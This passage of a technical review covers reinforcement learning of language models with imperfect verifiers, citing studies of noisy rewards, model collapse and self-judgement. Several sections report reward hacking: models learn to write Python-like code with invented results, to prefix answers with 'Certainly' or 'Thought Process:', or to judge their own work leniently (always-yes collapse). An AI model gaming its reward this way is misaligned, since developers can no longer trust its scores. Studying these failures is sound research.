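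Even in the theory, a verifier that rejects some correct answers can severely slow the last stage of training. With a perfect verifier, the remaining error eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², so reducing it to a tenth takes about three times as long. With a verifier that rejects some correct answers, the error falls in proportion to 1/t and the same reduction takes ten times as long, so a developer with a fixed budget will get a worse model.

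The claim also depends on how the developer trains the model. Many set-ups include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the base model. Rad and colleagues show that this penalty replaces the abrupt switch at J = 0 with a stable middle point. The model's final accuracy then depends on J, so noise affects that accuracy as well as how quickly the model reaches it.

Evidence from other experiments is mixed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, even though the reward was inverted for 40 percent of the questions. With clean rewards it reached 75.9 percent. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30 percent of the rewards were inverted. J is 0.4 at that error rate, and the theory predicts slower learning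 rather than collapse.

Some models improve even when J is zero. According to Gupta and Joshi, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gains largely vanished on a newer test, AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one possible explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of MATH-500, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. A higher benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the verifier was informative.

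### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Random flips have a convenient property: every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance, whatever it looks like. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, replaced the flips with fixed rules that a model can discover. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always compute the true accuracy. Each verifier made one kind of error. The pass@1 scores, in percent, were:

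| Verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
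| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random verifier errors mostly did modest harm. When the verifier rejected a particular format, the model learned to avoid it and then improved almost as if the verifier were perfect. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, because Qwen switched to Chinese. Verifiers that systematically accepted wrong answers did much more harm.

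The "python" result is a counterexample to using J as a guide. That verifier accepts every correct answer, so its TPR is 1 and J cannot fall below zero, yet accuracy fell almost to zero. Egashira and colleagues found that the model had learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, rather than merely inserting the word "python".

A plausible explanation is that a model settles into a style of answer before it reaches a result. Code-like answers earned the reward every time, while careful working earned it only when the result was correct. Training therefore favoured the code-like style, in which the model was almost never correct. The equation doesn't capture this effect because it gives all wrong answers the same acceptance rate and treats each problem separately, whereas rewarding a language model for a style on one problem can make it use that style on others.

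When answers earned the reward by opening with "Certainly", the model could still work carefully after that word, so it kept much of its skill. But once nearly every answer began that way, nearly every answer earned the reward, and the model had little left to learn from. The rule that accepted near misses had the same effect, with its FPR approaching 1 by about step 50. These plateaus fit the theory if J is measured again during training, because by then it has fallen almost to zero. Rad and colleagues say that the error rates can change and that J gives only the current direction. The plateaus therefore show that J can mislead when measured only before training, and the collapse shows that it can mislead even when measured at every step.

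Egashira and colleagues then tested 51 three-word phrases as triggers, all of which the base model used in 5 to 15 percent of its answers. For each phrase they calculated the "conditional advantage", which is positive if answers containing the phrase tend to be more accurate than average. Four examples with OLMo were:

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
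| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases that correlated with good answers led to plateaus. A phrase that correlated with bad answers caused collapse if it was common at the start, but tended to disappear if it was rare. Training with the "python" verifier did not harm an instruction-tuned Qwen model that never wrote "python". The same flaw in a verifier can therefore cause collapse or do no harm, depending on what the model tends to write before this training.

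A lower error rate does not necessarily make a verifier safer. Egashira and colleagues tested a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the true value. It made strictly fewer mistakes than the version that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it were worse. Using a perfect verifier on one step in ten largely repaired the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using one on every second step.

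Language models acting as judges have flaws of this kind. In one case described by Gupta and Joshi, a judge approved answers that merely began like reasoning, and after training, 94 percent of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another study they cite, judges that were at most 81 percent accurate left a model worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 81 percent accuracy means J = 0.62, so in practice a judge may need to be far better than chance.

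### Leaky test suites

Unlike Egashira and colleagues, who planted their errors, Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in a widely used test suite, and registered the main predictions and analyses in advance. The suite belongs to MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and an extended version has about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks, using the original tests as the reward in one set of runs and the extended tests in another, then used the extended tests to score both sets of runs on new tasks.

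After 400 steps, the runs with the original tests had received 8.37 points more reward than the other runs but scored only 0.20 points lower on new tasks. With 95 percent confidence, the true gap on new tasks was below 0.75 points. Most of the extra reward reflected neither a gain nor a loss in skill.

The original tests still separate right from wrong programs on average, so J is positive and the theory predicts that wrong programs should gradually disappear. But the share of rewarded programs that failed the extended tests declined only in a DeepSeek model and stayed level in the Qwen and Llama models. It did not grow in 800-step runs with the Llama and DeepSeek models, although a modest rise in the Llama runs could have gone undetected. Some of these rewarded programs failed because the extended tests were faulty, but an audit of all 2,821 that failed in the Qwen runs found that 48 percent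 were truly wrong.

The assumption that each verdict is decided independently at random fails in this case. A wrong program that passes three weak tests will pass them every time. It then earns the same reward as a correct program, so GRPO cannot distinguish them. An average J over the whole suite hides this. On tasks that Zhang had flagged as leaky before training, 45.9 percent of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1 percent on the others.

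These errors did not come to dominate the outputs as "python" did, probably because they shared no feature that the model could reuse. On the task with the largest number of persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. Untrained models also produced most of the same wrong results, which suggests that the tests let through old mistakes and that training did not create new ones. The tasks were short and the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so a stronger model might still find a general trick.

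### Training with no selection at all

Training a model on everything it writes amounts to using a verifier that accepts every answer. The true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are both 1, so J, the difference between them, is 0 and the model changes only through random drift.

That drift can still do harm when it accumulates. Suppose a model gives a certain correct answer 1 percent of the time. A sample of 100 answers has a 37 percent chance of missing it. If the sample does miss it, a new model that copies the sample exactly will never give that answer, and no later round can bring it back. Common answers also become more or less frequent by chance, and each new model starts with the last one's errors. Researchers call the resulting deterioration "model collapse".

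Training a model on its own unselected outputs can help for a while before it does harm. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) shows this only for linear regression with more parameters than training examples, a far simpler setting than language models. Each new model recovers only part of what the previous one had learned. If the true pattern is strong, early rounds lose mainly noise and the error falls. Later rounds lose more of the pattern itself and the error rises again.

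In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more capable language model writes text good enough to learn from. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open model whose original training text is public. They continued each version's pretraining for three rounds, each on a billion tokens that the current model had written. The model wrote either with no prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document.

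The average score on six benchmarks fell in all these runs, from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0 for the smaller model and from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6 for the larger one. Both models also became worse at predicting their original training text, although the larger model improved on this measure in the first round of one run. The declines were gradual, but the more competent model was no better protected against them.

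Nakamura and colleagues also tried selecting text by how predictable it was to the 7-billion-parameter model. Keeping the most predictable, middle or least predictable third did not raise the average above the base model's, so predictability was apparently a poor guide to which text was worth learning from. As a control, they trained on the same amount of real text, which raised the smaller model's average to 60.6 or 66.3, depending on the source. The larger model stayed at about 65. That is above the 64.5 it reached on its own text, but the small difference makes the comparison less clear-cut. Because the study tested only two sizes, it cannot exclude a threshold at some much larger scale.

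### How little outside help is enough

Adding a check can reverse the decline. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, trained Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, for five rounds on its own answers to GSM8K and MBPP. Its test accuracy, in percent, was:

| Training | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 27.4 |
| All of its own answers | 15.3 | 19.4 |
| Only its correct answers | 37.1 | 32.0 |
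| Its correct answers plus outside answers | 44.6 | 32.8 |
| Human-written solutions, one round | 36.9 | 25.8 |

The same model declined without selection and improved with it. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) had reached a similar result in theory and simulations, finding that synthetic data can be as good for training as clean data if the verifier uses the true answers.

However, stricter selection does not always help. Sheen and Zhou (2026) show in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* that, for linear regression, a tighter limit on errors can make the trained model worse, because it leaves fewer examples, and these tend to be ones the model already fitted well. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) likewise finds that the benefit depends on the number of samples and on the verifier's bias and selectivity.

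The last step in Amin and colleagues' method, adding outside answers, resembles boosting, a technique that builds an accurate predictor from many weak ones by concentrating on the examples they got wrong. Each round works as follows:

1. The model answers every question k times, and an exact check picks out correct answers.
2. An outside source answers the questions that the model failed. At least a fraction β of these answers must be correct, but nobody has to know which ones.
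3. The model trains on the accumulated data, including its own correct answers and the unchecked outside answers, which receive a small total weight α in each round.

Amin and colleagues prove that the model will eventually answer all but a fraction ε of N questions correctly. With high probability, it is enough to have

rounds T ≥ ln(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1

samples per question k ≥ (2 ln T + ln N)/β

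Suppose there are 7,000 questions, the target is 99 percent accuracy and α is 0.01. If half of the outside answers are correct, 16 rounds with 29 samples per question are enough. If only 5 percent are correct, the loop needs 147 rounds with 377 samples per question. It can still reach the target as long as β is above zero.

The proof works because the exact check lets later rounds reinforce only the correct answers from the outside source. In every round, this source solves at least a fraction β of the remaining questions. After training, the model repeats each of these correct answers often enough for sampling to find it again. The answer then passes the exact check and enters the training data with more weight in later rounds.

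The result rests on strong assumptions. The check on the model's own answers must be perfect, although the outside answers can be weak. The model must reproduce its training data exactly, including rare examples. The outside source must also keep its success rate β as the questions get harder, which happens because the model has already solved the easy ones. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed group of people probably couldn't do this unaided, but might if they corrected the model's nearly right answers.

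In the experiment, the outside source was the original Gemma model with a fixed sampling budget, so each unsolved question got more attempts as fewer remained. Its answers had also been checked against the answer key, which made the source less independent than in the theory. Using outside answers to randomly chosen questions gave 42.0 percent on GSM8K, so focusing on unsolved questions accounted for only 2.6 points of the improvement. On MBPP, random questions gave 33.4 percent, slightly better than focusing on unsolved ones.

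### A threshold on the verifier or on the model

With an external check, the condition J > 0 sets a threshold for the verifier only, because the model's accuracy cancels out. The model's accuracy affects only the cost and speed of training. An exact answer key has J = 1 whether the model is weak or strong, and a misleading key is not useful even if the model is very good at answering.

The separation is less clean with an imperfect verifier, because its error rates depend on the answers it receives. A better model can make subtler mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model-based verifier without an answer key accepted 32 percent of wrong answers from weaker models but 83 percent from stronger ones. With an FPR of 0.83, it would have to accept more than 83 percent of correct answers to keep J above zero. A verifier that is accurate enough at the start of training may therefore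 become too inaccurate as the model improves. Some self-play loops also need J to be well above zero. If the model checks its own answers, TPR and FPR measure its ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, so the verifier's threshold is also a threshold on the model.

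## When the model judges its own work

Many tasks have no answer key, test suite or proof checker. For these, a developer can ask the model itself which of its answers are right. This approach depends on checking being easier than solving, just as confirming that 7 × 13 = 91 is easier than finding the factors of 91. As with an outside verifier, filtering raises accuracy only if J is positive, but J now depends on the competence of the model being trained.

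### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the benefit of such filtering the generation-verification gap. Their definition covers any generator f and any verifier g. The verifier scores each answer y to a problem x, and a weight function w turns the score into a new probability:

reweighted f(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(score that g gives y)

For a simple filter, w is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones. The gap is then

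gap(f, g) = accuracy of reweighted f − accuracy of f

When a model judges itself, f and g are the same model. Measuring the gap requires no training, so the measurement excludes training's side effects. When Song and colleagues trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on filtered answers, accuracy rose by more than the gap because the models also learned to put answers in the required format.

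A model that is right 99 percent of the time can gain at most one point, however well it judges. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides each problem's gain by the room left for improvement:

relative gap = average over problems of (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

The earlier example of a verifier with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.6, which raised accuracy from 20 to 25 percent, has a gap of 5 points and a relative gap of 5/80, or 6 percent. On a problem that the model solves 90 percent of the time, the same verifier raises accuracy to 92.3 percent. The gap is only 2.3 points, but the relative gap is 23 percent. For a single problem and a verifier that accepts a share m of the answers, Bayes' rule gives

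gap = p(1 − p)J / m and relative gap = pJ / m

The relative gap can therefore grow simply because the model solves more problems, even if its judgement stays the same.

### Larger models and better judgement

Song and colleagues made what was probably the first systematic measurement of these gaps. They sampled 128 answers to each of 1,320 GSM8K questions from base models in several families, and had each model judge every answer once. In one method, "multiple choice", the score is the probability that the model gives to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In another, the model reasons in writing and then gives a mark out of 10. The results for the Qwen-1.5 family, in percent or percentage points, were:

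| Parameters | Accuracy | Gap, multiple choice (best fifth kept) | Gap, written mark of 8 or more | Relative gap, written mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3 | −1.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 4 billion | 50.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| 7 billion | 53.2 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 14 billion | 63.9 | −5.6 | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| 32 billion | 70.3 | −2.0 | 1.8 | 8.4 |
| 72 billion | 74.6 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 15.0 |

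When models write out their marks, the relative gap rises with nearly every increase in model size. Song and colleagues conjecture that it grows linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute. The absolute gap shows no such trend. Part of the rise in the relative gap follows arithmetically from larger models' higher accuracy. If all questions were equally hard and the largest model judged no better than the 1.8-billion-parameter model, the relative gap would still have risen from 3 to about 7 percent. The rest of the rise suggests that larger models judge better.

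Pairing different models as generator and verifier gives cleaner evidence. The gap grew with the size of the verifier when the generator was fixed. Larger generators shrank the gap for a given verifier, because their errors were harder to detect. When one model fills both roles, making it larger improves its judgment but also makes its errors harder to detect, which probably explains why the absolute gap stays level.

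Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve themselves because they lack a minimum of reasoning and instruction-following ability, but their results are mixed. Qwen-2 with 0.5 billion parameters gained between 3.4 and 4.6 points under three of the four multiple-choice filters and lost 6.6 under the fourth. It is the same size as the model in the first row, but it started at 26 percent accuracy and that model started at 11. Parameter count is therefore a poor way to state the threshold. The relation with compute is also less reliable outside base models, since it did not appear in two of the three instruction-tuned families that Song and colleagues tried.

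Combining two weak judgements can work better than using either alone. For Qwen-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, the multiple-choice filter gave a gap of 5.3 points and the written mark gave 2.8. Keeping only the answers that passed both gave 7.7, apparently because the two methods caught different mistakes.

### Facts and sudoku

Checking an answer can require as much knowledge as producing it. A model that lacks the information to say who won an election, for example, has little basis for rejecting a wrong name. Song and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice test on 3,610 trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The Qwen-2 models answered between 7 and 41 percent correctly, depending on size, but no gap reached one point.

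Newer work suggests that models are better at verifying facts than at stating them only when they have partly learned those facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. After each pass through the data, they asked the models to state the facts and to confirm or reject proposed answers. The models learned to verify a fact before they could state it. This gap usually closed as training continued, but later training on unrelated material reopened it, because the models lost the ability to state the facts faster than the ability to recognize them.

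The same pattern appears in commercial models. For basketball scores from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score about half the time, but it accepted 80 percent of correct scores and rejected 88 percent of incorrect ones, so J was 0.68. However, the researchers supplied the incorrect scores. A model's own wrong answers may be harder for it to reject because it already gives them a high probability. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether this gap between answering and judging could drive self-training, but they did find one danger for it. After they replaced a fact with a new version, models stated the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct.

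Sudoku is the opposite case, since checking a solution is mechanical. In the 4-by-4 version, every row, column and 2-by-2 box must contain the numbers 1 to 4. Song and colleagues gave models 288 such puzzles and asked them to reason in writing both when solving and when checking. Results for Qwen-2 were:

| Parameters | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.6 | 0.0 |
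| 7 billion | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 8.8 | 17.0 |

Filtering nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy, to 25.8 percent, and did nothing for the others. The failure of the 7-billion-parameter model was not only a shortage of correct answers. At 2.1 percent accuracy, 128 samples contain between two and three correct solutions per puzzle on average, and the model could not pick them out. Song and colleagues suggest that models see many worked checks of mathematics during pretraining but few of sudoku. Whatever the reason, the fact that a task is easy to check in principle does not mean that a given model can check it. (The table has no model between 7 and 72 billion parameters, so it cannot show how suddenly the ability appears.)

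### Knights and Knaves

A gap shows that a model's judgements contain useful information, but not how much of it survives training. Qi, Baby and colleagues tested this at Google in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), using logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose A says "B is a knave" and B says "We are both knights." If B were a knight, A would be one too, but A's statement would be false, which is impossible for a knight. So B is a knave and A is a knight. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and puzzles with more people are harder.

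Qi and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3. One round of training went as follows:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each puzzle with two or three people.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, judges each solution 16 times.
3. A solution counts as good if at least a share τ of the verdicts call it correct, and as bad if at least τ call it incorrect. The rest are discarded.
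4. The model trains on pairs of a good and a bad solution with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

In a second version, the verifier also writes criticism and the model revises its solution, up to four times. Training then uses pairs in which the verdict changed from incorrect to correct. As an upper reference, an oracle replaced the model's verdicts with the true ones in the first version. Accuracy on new puzzles with two to eight people, in percent, was:

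| Model | Before | Own verdicts (τ from 0.5 to 0.8) | With revision | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8 | 5.6 to 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| 4 billion | 31.0 | 38.4 to 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| 12 billion | 47.5 | 47.5 to 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

Three of the four filters made the smallest model worse, and the fourth raised its accuracy by only 0.6 points. A developer without true labels would not know which filter to choose. The 4-billion-parameter model improved with every filter, with a best result of 62 percent of the oracle's gain. With revision, the largest model achieved 87 percent of the oracle's gain. Qi and colleagues describe this result as 98.5 percent of oracle performance. That figure is correct for the final score, but it includes the accuracy the model had before training.

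The oracle run shows that the smallest model failed partly because it judged its own solutions poorly. The model solved 21 percent of the puzzles with two or three people, and the oracle selected enough good solutions from these to raise overall accuracy by 4.7 points. The rarity of correct solutions also limited what the model could learn, since even with the oracle it solved under 1 percent of puzzles with six to eight people.

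Qi and colleagues also examined the judges directly, on 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions for each model:

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, before training | 16 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 0.02 |
| 1 billion, after one round | 18 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 0.14 |
| 4 billion, before training | 26 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 0.10 |
| 4 billion, after one round | 31 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 0.44 |

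The smaller model's initial judgements were barely better than chance (J = 0.02). The larger model's were not much better (J = 0.10), but they were good enough to learn from. With so few solutions, each J has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the difference may be noise. Qi and colleagues put more weight on the share of correct solutions each model accepted, which was 32 percent for the smaller model and 52 percent for the larger. A judge that rejects most correct solutions leaves few positive examples. In a method that trains on pairs, it also teaches the model to avoid correct solutions.

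Revision also requires the model to fix more solutions than it breaks. In 100 trials with the 4-billion-parameter model, one revision corrected 27 wrong solutions and made 12 right ones wrong. In the smallest model, corrections and new errors nearly cancelled out.

### Is there a threshold at 30 percent?

Qi and colleagues conclude that a model needs a base accuracy of about 30 percent on these puzzles before its verdicts provide more signal than noise. That figure is the starting accuracy of the middle model, which started at 31 percent and succeeded. The next weaker model started at 8 percent and failed, so the experiment shows only that the threshold lies somewhere between 8 and 31 percent, for one task and one family of models.

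In an extra experiment in the same paper, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 17.3 percent to 19.4 percent, with or without revision. With an oracle, it reached 30.6 percent. The model therefore improved from well below the supposed minimum, but its gain was only 16 percent of the gain with an oracle. The usefulness of self-judgement seems to increase gradually rather than jump at 30 percent, but two model families and four starting points are too few to be sure.

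The minimum also depends on the test used to measure accuracy. Overall accuracy covers puzzles with up to eight people, but the models judged and trained only on those with two or three. Starting accuracies on these easier puzzles were 21 percent for the smallest Gemma model, 41 percent for Qwen and 62 percent for the middle Gemma model, which would suggest a very different minimum. On sudoku, filtering worked for a model that started below 9 percent.

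Self-judgement helped less outside puzzles. Qi and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on 20,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, a collection that includes proofs and open-ended science questions. Its score rose from 75.8 to 77.4 percent on MATH-500 and from 84.5 to 87.4 percent on word problems with tables, but did not rise on GSM8K. In a separate check, the untrained model's judgements were right 81 to 89 percent of the time on mathematics, compared with 53 to 60 percent on the puzzles. This comparison overstates how well the model judges mathematics, because if it solved three-quarters of the problems, a judge that approved every answer would be right about three-quarters of the time.

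### Self-rewarding language models

Logic puzzles have true answers against which to compare a verdict. For open requests, such as advice or an essay, a human preference is usually the closest thing to an answer key. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, act as its own judge of such responses. Before the loop began, they fine-tuned it on 3,200 requests with human-written responses and on 1,630 examples of how to evaluate a response. The evaluations were model-written, but the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings. Each round then had five steps:

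1. A separate, fixed model writes new requests in the style of the human ones.
2. The model in training writes four responses to each request.
3. It scores each response from 0 to 5, adding a point for each of five criteria such as relevance and completeness. It does this three times, and the scores are averaged.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a pair, unless they tie.
5. The model trains on the pairs with DPO, and the updated model serves as both writer and judge in the next round.

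Yuan and colleagues ran two such rounds. With GPT-4 as an outside judge, the model's responses beat those of GPT-4 Turbo 9.9 percent of the time before the first round, 15.4 percent after it and 20.4 percent after the second. The average response also more than doubled in length, and the researchers note that judges tend to rate longer responses more highly. Human comparisons also showed improvement, but the researchers made these themselves, on 50 requests. Gains in mathematics, code and reasoning were small, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3 to 57.7 percent over the two rounds.

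The model also became a better judge during the loop, although no new examples of judging were added. Before the loop began, the human-derived evaluation examples had raised its agreement with human rankings of paired responses from 65.1 to 78.7 percent. Agreement then rose to 80.4 percent after one round and 81.7 percent after two. Most of the measured improvement therefore came from human rankings. The starting model was also large and already a fair judge, so the experiment does not show that a model with poor judgement could begin this way.

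### Can repetition make up for a poor start?

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that training a model on its own judgments can work. Their mathematical model replaces the score a language model would write for its answer with a simpler reward, the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer. An exact update then raises every answer's probability to some power greater than 1 and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the power is 2 and three answers start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they have probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 after one round, and 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02 after two.

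Fu and colleagues measure the quality of the starting model by the average of 1 divided by the probability of its top answer, written κ₀. A model that gives its top answer a probability of 0.5 on every prompt has κ₀ = 2, and one that gives it 0.01 has κ₀ = 100. They prove that after one round with n samples, in the hardest cases, the share of prompts on which the top answer still has a probability of 0.5 or less is at least about

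√(κ₀ · log|Π| / n)

where |Π| is the number of candidate models. With too few samples for such an unconfident start, one round can't reliably work. After T rounds, the share of prompts on which the top answer's probability is at most 1 − δ is no more than about

(1 / (γδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here c is the lowest probability that any top answer has in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top answer and its nearest rival. The second term in the brackets contains the starting model's κ₀ and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds make up for a poor starting model.

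The formula supports only a weaker conclusion. The definition of c includes the starting model, so no top answer starts with a probability below c, and κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c. The second term is therefore never larger than the first, even after one round. Apart from logarithmic factors, any number of further rounds can at most halve the bound. A stronger result would need a definition of c that covers only the later rounds.

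The theorem also concerns confidence, not correctness. If the right answer in the example above is the one that starts with probability 0.3, two rounds reduce that probability to 0.11, while a wrong answer becomes much more likely. This counts as success under the theory. The theory also leaves out the written judgements that Yuan and colleagues used, which can favour an answer that the model rarely gives.

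### Always-yes collapse

A model that supplies its own reward can raise it by writing better answers or by judging more leniently. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) reports more lenient judging in Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere. The task was to follow instructions with several parts, such as a request for a two-paragraph reply that names a river and contains no commas. The method turns each request into a checklist, has a verifier answer yes or no to each item, and uses the share of yes answers as the reward.

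Dash and colleagues first used one set of weights as both writer and verifier, and trained the two roles jointly on that reward. The model's score on IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions a program can check, fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent in 400 steps. They attribute the drop to what they call always-yes collapse, in which the verifier approves nearly every item. J then falls toward zero, as it does for any verifier that accepts everything.

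In another of their experiments, a frozen copy of the starting model did the judging, and the score after 200 steps was 73.8 percent, almost exactly where it began. The model's initial judgement was too weak to help, but it did harm only when training could change it. Yuan and colleagues may have avoided the problem because their judge stayed fixed within each round and because they trained on differences between scores. If a judge adds a point to every response's score, the same responses still rank best and worst.

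Dash and colleagues reduce the collapse with three changes:

- The verifier judges each checklist item several times, which makes the reward less noisy.
- The model also trains as a verifier. Some of the training examples have known labels, and others are its own recent responses on which its verdicts were nearly unanimous or mostly negative.
- A penalty lowers the rate of yes verdicts on items that received at least one yes in a response that failed the checklist as a whole.

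With three verdicts per item, the labelled examples and a mild penalty, the score after 100 steps was 75.6 percent. Adding the model's own recent responses raised it to 76.3 percent, and using eight verdicts per item raised it to 77.0 percent. A penalty five times stronger had given only 74.8 percent, presumably because it also suppressed deserved approvals. These runs were much shorter than the one that collapsed, so they don't show that the remedy lasts for 400 steps. With the labelled examples, the model also no longer depends on its own judgement alone. Separate, more capable verifiers gave much higher scores of 82.4 and 84.0 percent after 200 steps.

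### Teaching a model to judge

Labelled examples can also improve the judge before it takes part in a loop. Wu and Raghunathan (2026) observe in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* that a model finds errors more easily when it can compare an attempt with a correct solution. They show one copy of Qwen3-8B the reference solution and have it criticize an attempt, then train a second copy to give the same criticism without seeing the reference. The trained verifier can then check attempts at new problems that have no available solution.

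One experiment used a trained verifier in a cycle of criticism and revision, without further training of the generator. Qwen3-8B answered 1.5 percent of very hard science questions correctly on its first attempt, 2.1 percent with its own untrained criticism, and 21.0 percent with the trained verifier. On hard mathematics problems, untrained verifiers gave rising scores to solutions whose accuracy had stopped improving.

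Wu and Raghunathan also trained the generator inside this cycle, but rewarded it only when its final answer matched the answer key. First-attempt accuracy had stopped rising at 23.7 percent under ordinary reinforcement learning. It reached 29.8 percent with the generator's own untrained criticism and 31.2 percent with criticism from the trained verifier. A judgement too unreliable to serve as the reward can therefore still help as advice, because an external check determines whether following it worked.

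### The wording of the question

A model's measured ability to judge also depends on how the developer asks. With the same model, Yuan and colleagues got 65.1 percent agreement with human rankings from their five-point prompt and 26.6 percent from another published prompt. Qi and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B four prompts for judging Knights and Knaves solutions, and the accuracy of its majority verdicts ranged from 70 to 92 percent. In the Cohere experiments, the outside judge GPT-OSS-20B had a J of 0.14 when it judged whole responses and 0.59 when it judged one requirement at a time.

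Wording can even determine whether training works. He and colleagues trained models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as using 4, 7 and 25 to make 53 (4 × 7 + 25). Checking a solution is easier than finding one, because it takes only arithmetic rather than search. Each model wrote solutions to 4,000 problems and judged them correct or incorrect, and those verdicts were the reward. He and colleagues class this reward as external, although it comes from the model being trained.

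Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved with one of two judging prompts but not the other. The instruction-tuned model of the same size improved with both, from above 60 percent accuracy to above 80 percent. He et al. conclude that following instructions is the key to a model judging its own work. The experiment only partly supports this, because the tuned model was also more accurate before training than the base model was after it. But the base model's two runs differed only in the prompt, so neither its size nor its starting accuracy can explain why one failed. In the successful runs, the verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit weaknesses in its own checking, and then recovered.

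These results make it hard to state a minimum size for self-judgement. Qi and colleagues acknowledge reports of self-improvement in models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, below the size at which they saw clear gains. The three methods they cite are weak counterexamples because they reward confidence or agreement among answers, without having the model judge its work. The Countdown result is a stronger counterexample because a model with 1.7 billion parameters did learn from its own verdicts, though on a task where checking is especially simple. Training can also lower the size required. In Wu and Raghunathan's revision cycle, a trained verifier with 1.7 billion parameters guided Qwen3-8B to 21.7 percent on hard mathematics problems, slightly above the 20.6 percent that Qwen3-8B reached with its own untrained judgement.

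## When the model's most common answer is taken as correct

A developer without an answer key can have the model answer each question several times and reward every answer that matches the most common one. This majority-vote reward needs final answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, but no judging prompt. Researchers often train the model this way on the same unlabelled questions they want answered, a method called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). According to *CoRE* (2026), TTRL raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 points across 42 pairings of models and benchmarks.

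This verifier's quality varies by problem. If the most common answer is right, the vote accepts every correct answer and no wrong one, so J is 1. If the most common answer is wrong, the vote rejects every correct answer and accepts some wrong ones, so J is negative.

### The balance point at one-half

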